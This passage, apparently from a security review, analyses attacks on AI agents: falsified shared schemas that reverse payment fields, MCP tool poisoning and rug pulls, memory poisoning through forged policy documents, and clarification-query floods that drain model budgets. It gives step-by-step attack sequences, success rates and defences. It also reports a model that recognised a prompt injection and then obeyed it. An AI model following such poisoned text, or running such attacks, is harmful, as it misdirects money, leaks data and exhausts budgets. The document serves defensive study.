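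A model may also change how it reads a term during a conversation. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to read one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". A single later sentence about an ordinary mouse turned its predictions back towards the usual word. An agent could likewise start with the swapped payment fields and drift back to their usual meanings after a partner mentions "the sender" in passing, while its validator keeps using the locked file. Nobody has shown this for a current model, and the test measured next-word probabilities, not actions.

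The closest thing to the payment swap is a small experiment on output schemas, the forms that a developer gives a model to fill in. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, asked models to sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with invented names such as "tomil" and "varek". The system prompt defined each category correctly. In the test condition, the schema carried the same four definitions attached to the wrong names. Accuracy, in per cent and with reasoning modes off, changed as follows:

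| Model | Correct definitions in the prompt only | Shuffled definitions added in the schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84 | 66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53 | 7 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent, so Haiku, at 7 per cent, was mostly applying the false definitions. GPT-5.4 was unaffected but its successor, GPT-5.5, lost 27 points, so newer models are not always safer here.

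These figures can't be used to estimate a rate for poisoned payments. The test may overstate the danger because an invented label, unlike "sender", has no ordinary meaning to counteract a false definition. But the test may also understate it, because Lin's models were given the correct definitions too, and an agent that has fetched a poisoned context may not have them.

Field names can affect which tool a model chooses, even without a false definition. Li and colleagues gave five models a choice between two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. When the field was renamed from `to` to `recipient_id`, models chose the renamed tool in only 1 to 10 per cent of trials. With `receiver`, they chose it in 35 to 51 per cent, which is close to an even split. Models probably take `recipient_id` to mean an account number, whereas the requests gave an email address. A context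 author who redefines `sender_id` is working against similar associations. A cautious author would pick a name such as `paying_account`, which is harder to misread and looks odd next to a swapped definition.

### Four ways to supply a false file

The first way to falsify shared definitions is to take over the registry, the store from which agents fetch contexts, and replace the file behind an existing label. Agora's hashes would expose such a replacement. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) still rates Agora as high risk for updates, because old or fake protocol documents could spread from agent to agent. Its ratings are based on reading specifications. When the label is a hash, the remaining danger is that an attacker persuades agents to adopt a different document.

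An attacker can also leave the genuine file alone and publish another under a similar name, such as `urn:contexts:payments:v1.1`. MCP servers can be imitated in the same way. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that clients recognise a server by its name and description, without cryptographic proof of who runs it, and that no central registry enforces naming rules.

An attacker can also publish an honest definition, wait for people to approve it, and then change it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, inspected the code of eleven frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. None compares a tool's description with the one it received earlier. When they reported the problem to the team behind MCP's software development kit, the team rejected the report and said the protection was "host-side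 review of tool calls", meaning review by the application that runs the agent. The team had a fair point that a notification of changes is useless if the attacker's server sends it, but a framework could store a hash of each description and compare it at the next connection without the server's help.

The last way in requires no break-in at all, because in version 3's handshake the agent that selects the context also gives the address of the "authoritative" schema. (The paper's security section would add a signature check.) Suppose a supplier's agent opens a conversation with a customer who owes 100 dollars:

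1. The customer's agent selects the payment context and gives the address of a false copy that it controls.
2. The supplier's agent fetches the file and locks the context.
3. To request its money, it puts the supplier in `sender_id`, which the false copy defines as the account to be credited, and the customer in `receiver_id`.
4. The customer passes the message to a payment system that uses the genuine definitions. There it is an order for the supplier to pay the customer 100 dollars.

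The supplier's agent did send that order, so if it signed the message, the signature would be valid. JSON-LD, a web data format whose files can also point to their definitions by address, has the same problem.

In one real incident, an attacker used another project's name and then changed the software after users had approved it. In September 2025, the email company Postmark found that somebody had published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public store of JavaScript code. Postmark had never released its MCP server there. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the publisher had copied a legitimate project of the same name from GitHub, and the copy had about 1,500 downloads a week. The first 15 versions behaved properly, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email. Koi Security, which reported the theft,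 noted that the AI assistants using the package kept sending email without question.

This incident is good evidence that the two routes work on real users, but weaker evidence about false definitions, because the attacker changed the program and did not need to change the description. An assistant that read the description perfectly would still have leaked the mail, and comparing descriptions between versions would not have caught the new line in the program. A shared context contains no program, so the attacker would have to put the deception in the definitions themselves, where comparing files could find it.

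### Two tools with one name

Anbiaee and colleagues tested what happens when an agent finds two providers for the same tool name. In their scenario, a bank's assistant authorises payments through an approved company. That company and an attacker each run an MCP server that offers a payment authorisation tool with the same name. The attacker can publish a server but can't break into other machines, defeat encryption or intercept traffic. The researchers repeated one payment task 100 times in each of seven conditions and counted a violation whenever the call went to the attacker's server.

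| How the client chose | Condition | Violations in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| First match in a fixed list | Approved server listed first | 0 |
| First match in a fixed list | Attacker listed first | 100 |
| First match in a registry folder | File names put the approved server first | 0 |
| First match in a registry folder | File names put the attacker first | 100 |
| Best match between task and description | Approved server has the signs of trust | 0 |
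| Best match between task and description | Attacker has the signs of trust | 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Attacker copies the description exactly | 52 |

The rows with 0 and 100 follow from the rules. A program that always takes the first match will do the same thing 100 times, so each of those rows amounts to one observation. The 52 is about what a coin toss would give. The experiment shows that nothing in MCP ties a tool's name to its provider, so an attacker who controls the order of a list or the wording of a description can decide where the call goes. It doesn't estimate how often payments are misdirected in practice.

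Real language models may be nearly as easy to steer. Li and colleagues found that when candidate tools differ only in their names, models often choose the one listed first. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, avoids the choice by refusing to load two tools with the same name. Of the 45 attacks in their study, 14 reused a legitimate tool's name, and this rule blocked all of them, although the developers apparently did not intend it as a defence against poisoning.

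### Instructions inside tool descriptions

Most measurements of false definitions in MCP concern tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's description. The description defines the tool and its parameters for the model, much as a shared context would, and the model receives it before the user asks for anything.

The first large test was *MCPTox* (2025) by Wang, Gao and colleagues. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 cases, each pairing a harmless user request with a poisoned tool. The poisoned tool never runs, but its description is meant to make the model misuse a legitimate tool. The attack succeeds if the model issues the harmful call. Across 20 model configurations, all using models that are now old, the average success rate was 36.5 per cent and the highest was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

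Parameter tampering, one of the three types of attack, is similar to the swapped payment fields. The model makes the call that the user asked for but with a changed value. One description contained an instruction to replace the recipient of any email with the attacker's address, supposedly for "secure routing". This type succeeded in 46.7 per cent of cases on average, compared with 36.7 and 26.7 per cent for the two types that made the model call an unrelated tool. Wang and colleagues suggest that models miss it more easily because the call matches what the user wanted.

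Wang and colleagues also moved attack texts from an older test, which had placed them in tool results, into tool descriptions. With one small model, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, these texts succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for descriptions written for the attack. They attribute the failure to a missing trigger, since the older texts gave an order but did not say when to carry it out. A false definition of `sender_id` would not have this weakness, because it applies whenever a message uses the field.

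Shaikh and Montaruli ran a more demanding test in July 2026. They connected 18 models to a legitimate server with five working tools and to a malicious server with poisoned descriptions, and put a secret in a shared folder. They tried 45 attacks in this setup through each of the eleven frameworks and directly through OpenAI's programming interface. An attack counted as successful only if the agent issued a harmful call or contacted the attacker's server, not if it merely planned to.

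The attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of valid runs. The secret demonstrably reached the attacker in 255 runs, or just under 3 per cent, but this figure understates the danger because many attacks sent their data to a dummy tool that recorded the call and transmitted nothing. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Success rates ranged from 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon's Nova Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 12.4 per cent. Nine of the twelve set-ups fell between 23 and 26 per cent. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 10 runs, but in four of those the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

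The best of these rates are encouraging, but the attacks came from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones. Also, in some of Fable 5's runs, the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced anything. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded those runs. If they were all counted as successful attacks, Fable 5's rate would be 13.5 per cent.

The larger problem is that a swapped definition contains no instruction for a model to resist. A model that applies definitions as faithfully as GPT-6 Astra did in Wu and Xiao's test would probably also accept a swapped one, such as "`sender_id`: the account to be credited".

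Automatic scanning has the same weakness. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for commands followed by tool names or web addresses, for encoded text and for unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

### From one agent's tools to a context that many agents share

The evidence about tools applies best to the routes an attacker could use to corrupt a shared context. MCP tools and shared contexts both have names that anyone can imitate and files that can change behind a fixed label, and `postmark-mcp` shows that attackers already exploit both weaknesses. Anbiaee and colleagues say that their experiment does not apply directly to A2A, Agora or a fourth protocol, ANP, because only MCP standardises calls from an agent to a tool. But the violations occurred because two suppliers used the same name and nothing proved which was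 genuine, and that condition would exist for any context that agents identify by label alone.

The success rates carry over much less well. In every test of tool poisoning, a model could ignore the description, but a validator will apply whatever file it holds, so Fable 5's 0.4 per cent does not indicate how the semantic layer around it would behave. These tests also had only one model reading the poisoned text, so they could not produce the mismatch between two agents, or between an agent and a bank, that moves the money in the payment example.

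A false context could also affect more agents than a malicious MCP server. The server affects only those who install it, and the attacker has to persuade each of them to install it. A false context from a registry would reach every agent that fetches it, and an attacker could use the handshake to give one to a company that has installed nothing. Because agents reuse a locked context, a single bad fetch can affect many later exchanges.

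Sharing does give defenders one advantage, because every partner that uses a payment context holds its own copy, and any two of them can compare hashes before money moves. A poisoned tool description may have no other copy to compare it with. Crude swaps would probably be noticed quickly even without this check, since a shop that loses 100 dollars on every sale will soon complain. A patient attacker would make a smaller change, such as changing whether an `amount` field includes tax, and the two companies might argue about their invoices for some time before anyone compared the definitions.

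## How does false context persist in shared memory?

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so developers give agents a memory, a store of text outside the model that the agent can write to and search. A shared context changes only when someone publishes or serves a different file, but an agent's memory can change in every session. In memory poisoning, which has its own entry in OWASP's top ten, an attacker plants false or hostile content in that memory.

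### From a note to the model's input

Memory systems differ in detail, but most work in four steps:

1. Write: something in a session leads the agent to save a note, such as a user's preference or a summary of a document.
2. Store: the software files the note, sometimes after rewriting it or merging it with others. Many systems use a vector store, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
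3. Retrieve: in a later session, the software compares the new request with the stored notes and picks the closest few.
4. Insert: it places those notes in the model's input beside the user's request.

The wording around inserted notes can give them extra authority. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), the prompt presents shared records as kept because the team "reached a verified successful outcome", even though one of them is poisoned.

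Suppose a customer owes a supplier 100 dollars and emails the supplier's agent to say that, in their payment messages, `sender_id` means the account to credit. The agent saves this as a fact about the customer. A month later, it prepares a request for the money, retrieves the note and puts the supplier in `sender_id`. Under the genuine payment context, that message orders the supplier to pay the customer. Nobody changed the context file, so comparing its hash with that of a partner's copy would not reveal the attack.

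If several agents read the same store, one poisoned note can mislead all of them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to workplace assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, which works inside the chat service Slack. There, one agent serves a whole channel and builds up a record from everyone's messages. The attacker doesn't need to contact the agent that does the damage. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a poisoned note can move from one agent's private memory to a shared store when the system rates it as useful, and then reach a second agent that never exchanged a message with the first.

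A false note is harder to check than a false schema because it has no version or formal definition, and there may be no other copy to compare it with. It is usually free text that the software retrieved because it resembled the request. Often nobody can tell where it came from. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, three popular agent frameworks, by default treat every document in the store as equally trusted and keep no record of its origin.

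### A forged policy document

Ahad and colleagues tested how a single forged document can affect a three-agent reporting system. One agent retrieves company policies, another summarises the obligations in them, and a third writes a report for executives. All three share a store of 90 genuine documents, and each receives the three documents that best match its query. The system adds their outputs to the store after every session. The company's rules forbid certain identifiers in the reports, such as customer numbers.

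The attacker only has to upload one document. It looks like a compliance policy, typically cites a real regulation, and presents the forbidden identifier as something reports should include. The filters pass it, and the store saves it without recording that it came from outside. In later sessions the agents retrieve it, take it for company policy and follow it. Ahad and colleagues call this sequence a "trust laundering chain".

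The researchers tested 70 forged documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. They excluded five because their main model, gpt-oss-20b, included the identifier even without the forgery. In 59 of the remaining 65 cases, the model cited the forged document as its authority in its reasoning before complying. On average, the forgeries raised the share of agent outputs containing the identifier by 69 percentage points with gpt-oss-20b and by 51 with Mistral 7B, the least affected of the five small open models tested.

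They call the effect "semantic norm drift", meaning that the agents' idea of what the rules require moves away from the actual rules, although nobody has altered the model. In 74 per cent of the valid cases, at least two of the three agents complied straight away, which is faster than the word "drift" suggests. With the 14 strongest documents, the rate of safe outputs fell to 19 per cent of its starting level within five sessions and was still at that level after 20.

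Two claims in the abstract are stronger than the results behind them. One is that four safety classifiers detected nothing across 510 checkpoints, where a checkpoint is one inspection of an upload, a retrieved text or a finished output. This is true of only two of the classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20 per cent of the finished outputs, and WildGuard flagged 30 per cent of the finished outputs and 14 per cent of the uploads. The main text also gives the number of checkpoints as 508. Ahad and colleagues count 54 documents that worked and got past all four classifiers, but the outputs WildGuard flagged should alone leave no more than 49.

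The disguise may also matter less than they suggest. When they reduced five of the forgeries to bare commands, AprielGuard still caught only one, even though its makers had trained it on memory poisoning. It did catch all ten examples of two older attacks.

Ahad and colleagues tried three automated methods for finding the cause of 64 failures. One attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the memory and 32 to the model, and the third classed all 64 as ambiguous. Their claim that an attribution system blamed the model every time is therefore true of only one method. They also offer a proof that no audit of the model can tell a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. The proof assumes that nothing in the session logs reveals the forgery, yet those logs include the retrieved text, and the agent usually named the document in its reasoning. An investigator who read the retrieved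 text or the reasoning, or reran the task with an empty store, would have a good chance of finding the forgery. The practical warning still seems right, since a company that retrains its model and leaves the store alone will see the problem return.

The size of the harm is also uncertain. A plain text search found the identifier in 19 per cent of outputs, while a language model acting as judge found it in 88 per cent. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs conveyed the identifier without naming it, so it is unclear how many would have exposed a real customer. Their description of how they chose the documents also contains a slip. Reviewers rated how worrying each document looked on a scale where 1 meant "highly concerning", and the researchers kept those that scored 2.5 or lower, which, taken literally, means they kept the suspicious ones.

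### What makes an agent easy to poison

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which outside text gets into memory:

- The text tells the agent to remember something, and it does.
- The developer's prompt tells the agent to save anything relevant, and the agent decides that the text qualifies.
- The conversation grows too long, so the agent condenses it into notes, including the hostile part.
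- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill, with the attacker's step in it.

They trace these to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which source a text came from. Two are in the prompts, whose rules on what to save are vague and whose rules for condensing text ignore its source. The other five are in the surrounding system, which saves notes without checking them, puts all sources in one context window, lets an attacker trigger condensing with a long text, adds new skills without checking them, and builds on a poisoned skill each time self-improvement runs.

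Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attacks in six classes. They ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. "Stored" below is the percentage of attacks that got a false note into memory, and "used" is the percentage of those notes that affected the agent's behaviour in a later session.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used |
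|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18 | 44 | 43 | 86 |
| Command that waits for a common reply from the user | 68 | 14 | 76 | 93 |
| Repetition, so that the claim survives condensing | 45 | 11 | 85 | 70 |
| Plausible false fact | 8 | 6 | 65 | 42 |
| Invented record of a past success | 32 | 12 | 73 | 35 |
| Hostile step in a new skill | n/a | n/a | 58 | 62 |

Multiplying the two rates for each class gives an average success of about 5 per cent on OpenClaw and 43 per cent on HERMES. Both ran the same model, so the difference comes from their design. HERMES saves more freely and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's agent has to search for it. The features that make HERMES more vulnerable are also meant to make it better at long tasks. Dash and colleagues excluded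 memory stores with several users, so these rates describe false context that carries over from one agent's session to its later ones.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) varied the memory software instead. The researchers connected GPT-5.6 Luna to five memory systems and gave it sequences of ordinary office, travel, banking and chat tasks. In one early session they added hostile text to a tool's output, then let the agent carry on. They also had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the text to suit each memory system. The table shows the percentage of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

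| Memory system | Plain text, one type of work | Rewritten text, one type of work | Mixed work after about 50 harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21 | 44 | 5 |
| Graphiti | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Letta | 15 | 46 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 21 | 3 |
| Memora | 20 | 30 | 5 |

Nearly all of these systems stored the hostile text almost every time, so they differed mostly at retrieval. Graphiti kept the whole text but returned only short facts about how things relate, and in one run the researchers inspected, those facts omitted the attack. A-MEM searches complete session notes and Memora can return original episodes, so both returned the hostile text far more often. Mem0 extracts facts before saving, which kept out about 40 per cent of the plain texts.

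The attack also spread inside the memory. An agent that obeyed the hostile text saved a record of doing so, and later sessions retrieved that record too. With the rewritten text, in 18 per cent of the sessions where Graphiti returned anything poisoned, it returned only these records, not the original note, so deleting the note would not have helped.

### Does a full memory protect the agent?

Researchers disagree on how realistic these attacks are. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) doubt that they would work well on a system in daily use. They tested a hospital assistant whose memory all staff share. The attacker, an ordinary user, told it that one patient's data was now under another patient's number, hoping that colleagues would get the wrong records. With GPT-4o-mini and an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 per cent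 of the time. The success rate fell to 7 per cent when the memory held six genuine records, two of them about that patient. It rose to 38 per cent when the assistant retrieved ten records instead of three and the attacker sent four messages instead of two.

Genuine records gave protection by taking the places that the false one needed. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital's far larger memory would give even more protection. But they tested one pair of patients and one question, and their assistant compared texts by spelling, so a genuine record naming only the right patient was a closer match than a false one naming both. A system that compared meanings might have ranked them differently.

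*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests an attacker who has no access to the agent and only sends its user an email or a calendar invitation, for instance to say that a colleague's address has changed. The agents already held memories of a simulated working week. Across five memory systems and four models, the false content entered memory about 98 per cent of the time. When the user later made a related request, that content was activated about 60 per cent of the time on average. The attackers worded their messages to resemble common office requests.

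Modern memory software extracts and rewrites text before saving it, which can destroy the carefully worded payloads used in early attacks. *MemPoison* gets around this by tying the false claim to a trigger phrase that looks like a name, because models tend to copy names unchanged. The attack succeeds up to 95 per cent of the time, but it works only when the trigger appears in a later request.

These results are compatible if the effect of a false record depends on whether the store also holds a true one on the same point. A hospital has many records about a patient, but an office assistant may have only one note about a colleague's new address, and if that note is false, no other record contradicts it. A private understanding about what `sender_id` means would probably also be recorded in only one note.

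MemoryDojo's last column partly supports the sceptics, because the highest success rate after the long history was only 5.3 per cent of later tasks. Mixing the types of work explains some of the fall, but Letta still reached about 15 per cent in mixed work without the history. Even so, the attack on Memora succeeded at least once in 45 per cent of runs. That figure is more worrying when many agents read one store, since a single wrong payment may be all the attacker wants. Some companies evidently find the effort worthwhile. Ahad and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft report that found 31 companies in 14 industries poisoning the memory of AI assistants.

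### Origin labels and separate stores

The most direct remedy is to record where each note came from. Ahad and colleagues marked every uploaded document as external. When an agent retrieved one, their system deleted phrases such as "must include the … field" before passing the document to the model. They report that this blocked 107 of 110 attacks. An earlier system, FIDES, lost its labels when a session ended and blocked only nine.

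The method did much worse in a second set of results. It blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports but only 14 of 31 on health records, and just one of 16 with gpt-oss-20b and Mistral 7B. The labels survived every time, but these two models inferred from the other medical text in memory that identifiers belonged in the report. An attacker could also phrase the rule so that the deletion pattern misses it.

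Labels also fail when an agent summarises an external document, because the summary counts as internal. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) fixes this by making every note inherit the lowest trust level among its sources. The agent may still mention an untrusted note in an answer, but it can't use one to make a payment or change a setting without confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action. In tests on eight leading models, attacks that disguised a note's origin succeeded up to 68 per cent of the time against existing defences and never against this one, which still allowed legitimate tasks.

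That is the best result for any of these defences, and in the payment example it would have stopped the supplier's agent from acting on the customer's email. But it depends on the system labelling each incoming channel correctly, and Louck excludes memory shared between agents. *MemLineage* (2026) also points out that without cryptographic protection, someone who can write to the store could relabel the entries.

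Another approach is to keep private and shared stores apart and check whatever moves between them. MAPLE-Guard checks a note when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. Xiong and colleagues compared this with applying the same risk score only at retrieval. In a test of choosing actions in simulated apps, using all four checks raised the defence's success rate from 65 to 88 per cent, and the damage from retrieved poison fell from 22 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The score uses fixed rules and needs no extra model calls. But after each task the guard also received feedback, based on the benchmark's answer key, on whether the agents had answered correctly, and a company would rarely have such a key.

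Giving users completely separate memory stores would stop one user's false note from reaching another, but it would also remove the shared experience that made a common store attractive. A hostile email could still poison the private store of the person who receives it.

### Filters, comparisons and removal tests

Filters for ordinary prompt injection miss many false memories. Dash and colleagues tried four, and the best, PromptArmor, caught 84 per cent of attacks with an explicit command or trigger but only 43 per cent of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help.

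A filter designed for memory can do better. Torres and colleagues had a language model score each candidate note on a seven-point checklist, including its source and whether it could redirect messages, and had another model review the scores. This cut the share of attacks that reached memory from about 98 to 15 per cent with three of their four models. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, 77 per cent still reached memory. Adding a second check at retrieval brought overall attack success below 12 per cent for the three stronger models and to 20 per cent for Llama. Answers got slightly worse, and each note required up to two extra model calls. The researchers did not test attacks written to satisfy the checklist.

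Such scores are only as reliable as the model that assigns them. Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that gives each note a trust score from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, which kept poisoned notes out but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82, of which 54 were poisoned, and gave every one of them a perfect score. If trust is based on an agent's past conduct instead, an agent can behave well for a long time and then start writing false notes, as *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes.

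A-MemGuard tries to find false memories by looking for notes that depart from the consensus. When Ahad and colleagues tested it on their policy documents, it blocked eight of ten legitimate ones and missed seven of 14 forgeries. The samples are small, but a compliance department could hardly use a store that rejects most of its policies. An attacker can also create a false consensus by planting several notes that support each other, so Louck's rule counts independent sources instead of notes.

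After harm has occurred, a company can look for the cause by removing documents from the shared store one at a time and rerunning the task. Ahad and colleagues found the forged document this way in 21 of 24 cases and had no false alarms in 14 clean ones, but they met their own targets only after six rounds of the experiment, with changes between rounds. Each removal requires three more runs of all the agents, so searching a large store takes many runs unless the forged document is among the most frequently retrieved, which the method tries first. In the three cases it missed, gpt-oss-20b kept putting patient identifiers in its reports after the forged document was removed, because the store was by then full of the agents' own medical reports.

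## How can a flood of valid requests disable an agent?

An attacker can also disable an agent without telling it anything false. In semantic denial of service, or semantic flooding, every request is valid and looks harmless, but answering it takes much more computing than sending it. The requests use up the victim's model budget, which is the money or computing capacity available for running the language model. Unlike a traditional flood, which fills the victim's network connection, a semantic flood can do this while the network is nearly idle.

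The result depends on whether the victim has capped its spending. Without a cap, the agent keeps working and the bill keeps growing, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, call denial of wallet. With a cap, the agent stops when the money runs out, and honest customers get no answer either. (Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, use the same term for a different attack, in which a hidden loudspeaker plays a false safety alarm and the robot halts. Nothing runs out in that case.)

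### Cheap to ask, expensive to answer

Amplification is the victim's cost divided by the attacker's. If a message costs 0.001 cents to send and 0.6 cents to answer, the amplification is 600. An attacker with a small budget needs high amplification.

Version 3 of the Cisco paper suggests clarification requests for this purpose. Fleming and colleagues imagine thousands of QUERY messages, each reporting an ambiguous parameter. Against a booking agent, the attack would go like this:

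1. The attacker's program completes the semantic handshake and locks the travel context.
2. It fills in a template with a vague destination and sends it as a QUERY. This takes no language model.
3. The victim's semantic layer checks the message, finds it valid and accepts it.
4. The victim's model reads the query, along with the context's definitions and any earlier messages, and writes an answer. The victim pays for all of that text.
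5. The attacker's program ignores the answer and sends another query with a different destination, so that the victim can't reuse the stored answer.

Clarification suits the attacker because the protocol responds to ambiguity by triggering the resource-intensive step. Vague messages are also easier to produce than precise ones. Honest travellers ask for flights to "New York" too, so no single query is evidence of an attack.

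However, step 4 does not always need a model. Ordinary code could look up New York and return the three airport codes, and the victim would use almost no compute on the query. The attack works on questions that the schema can't answer, or on implementations that send every query to the model. The system the Cisco group tested also uses a model to find ambiguous fields, so a vague request makes its recipient call a model before anyone has asked a question.

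### A limit of ten queries a minute

Version 3 proposes a rule for the semantic firewall that would limit each agent to ten such queries a minute. If each query uses 2,000 tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word) and the victim's provider charges $3 per million tokens, each query costs the victim 0.6 cents.

- One identity that stays within the limit uses 20,000 tokens a minute, which costs 6 cents a minute or 86.40 dollars a day.
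- A thousand identities within the limit send 10,000 queries a minute. These use 20 million tokens and cost 60 dollars a minute, or 86,400 dollars a day.

A company that caps its spending at $1,000 a day would lose the use of its agent in under 17 minutes, even though no sender had broken the rule.

What matters is the price of an identity and how long it lasts. Let *r* be the number of queries allowed per minute, *c* the victim's cost per query, *T* the number of minutes before the victim blocks an identity, and *p* the attacker's price for a new one. If sending messages costs practically nothing, the amplification is

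*A* = *rcT* / *p*

With the figures above, *rc* is 6 cents a minute. An identity that costs 1 dollar and lasts a day gives an amplification of about 86. If the victim blocks it within 16 minutes, the attacker spends more than the victim. If identities are free, the attacker spends less than the victim, however quickly the victim blocks them. The protection a per-identity limit gives therefore depends on how much a new identity costs.

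The assumed 2,000 tokens may well be too low. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) measured ordinary requests to an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A typical request used about 60,600 input tokens and cost 19 cents at list prices, because the software sends its standing instructions and tool descriptions with every model call. The price per million tokens is roughly 3 dollars, as in the example, but the request uses thirty times as many tokens. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the real bill.

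An attacker may not need many identities. Layer 8 lets one agent publish a message to many subscribers, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that one malicious publisher can load all of them at once. If an attacker publishes ten vague messages a minute to a thousand agents, and each agent spends 0.6 cents interpreting each message, the total is again 60 dollars a minute, from a single sender that stays within every subscriber's limit. Each agent spends only 6 cents of this, so the attack would hurt most where one company runs many of the subscribers.

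### One agent with a hostile tool

Most of the experiments closest to this attack involve a single agent that uses a tool or skill the attacker controls, and none floods an agent with clarification requests. Controlling a tool or skill takes more access than flooding, which only requires sending messages.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered MCP tool servers to withhold their results until the agent had made several long, pointless calls, and then return the correct answer. They tested the attack in a simulator, using 464 requests and six models, all now old. It raised the average output per request from between 87 and 1,298 tokens, depending on the model and the dataset, to between about 57,000 and 90,000.

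In 76 to 96 per cent of cases the attack took effect and the final answer was still correct, so a user who looked only at answers would have seen nothing wrong. Other users would have noticed, because unrelated jobs on the same hardware ran at about half their normal speed. Safety models that read the whole session record flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks, because they look for dangerous content and the attacks contained none.

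The paper's headline figure is a 658-fold increase in the victim's output tokens. This compares the victim's usage with its own normal usage, not with the resources the attacker used, so it is not amplification as defined above. Normal usage in that case was only 87 output tokens, so almost any waste would produce a large multiple.

Dong and Lu tested a similar attack in more realistic conditions, using a complete OpenClaw installation and commercial models. Their malicious skill also required several rounds of pointless work before it returned a correct result. The table shows the median cost of one request, at list prices, under the most demanding version of the attack.

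| Model | Ordinary request | Request under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9 cents | 28.6 cents | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 cents | 2.3 cents | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.7 cents | 101.1 cents | 5.4 times |

These increases are far smaller than 658-fold because an ordinary request to a real agent is already expensive, and because these agents could run programs. Instead of writing out the long text that the skill demanded, they often wrote a short script to produce it. Most of the extra cost came from repeatedly reading the growing record of the session.

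Even the 14.8 figure may be slightly too high, because the ordinary requests were different tasks from the attacked ones. When Dong and Lu compared one Gemini run with a matched request, token use rose 8.9 times. Claude also failed to return the expected result in the most expensive condition, so that user would have paid a dollar without getting it.

Zhang and colleagues studied why the record of a session becomes so expensive. An agent usually keeps each tool result and includes it in every later model call, and the provider charges for it each time. They call such text persistent billable state. If the first call contains *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, the total input over *N* calls is

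*NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)*T* / 2

With *P* at 2,000 and *T* at 1,000, ten calls use 65,000 tokens and twenty use 230,000. In the twenty-call session, the victim pays for 190,000 tokens of tool results, although the tool supplied only about a tenth of that. The attacker therefore gains most by prolonging the session.

The main experiment consisted of 243 runs with six families of models. The attacker controlled the results of a tool that the victim had already approved, and padded them with extra text and reasons to call the tool again. Among the sessions with list prices, the median attack cost 72 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive harmless session cost 2.5 cents, though it involved a different task.

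The paper also reports an amplification of 14,293, which is the total input of one session divided by the input of that session's first call. A long session without an attack would also score well above 1, and the measure does not account for the resources the attacker uses.

A smaller test better isolates the effect of the padding. When Zhang and colleagues held sessions to four rounds, the two more effective attacks raised the cost by 19 to 31 per cent over harmless sessions of the same length. A third attack, which starts with small results and enlarges them later, made no difference to the cost on one provider and was cheaper than the harmless session on the other. The large bills depended on the agent continuing for many rounds, but with Llama 3.3 70B, all nine runs of the bluntest attack ended within two rounds.

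### Loops between several agents

An attacker can also waste computation by making connected agents keep each other busy. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a message that makes an agent repeat useless work and pass the message to its neighbours. They counted an agent as blocked once it kept producing the same useless response.

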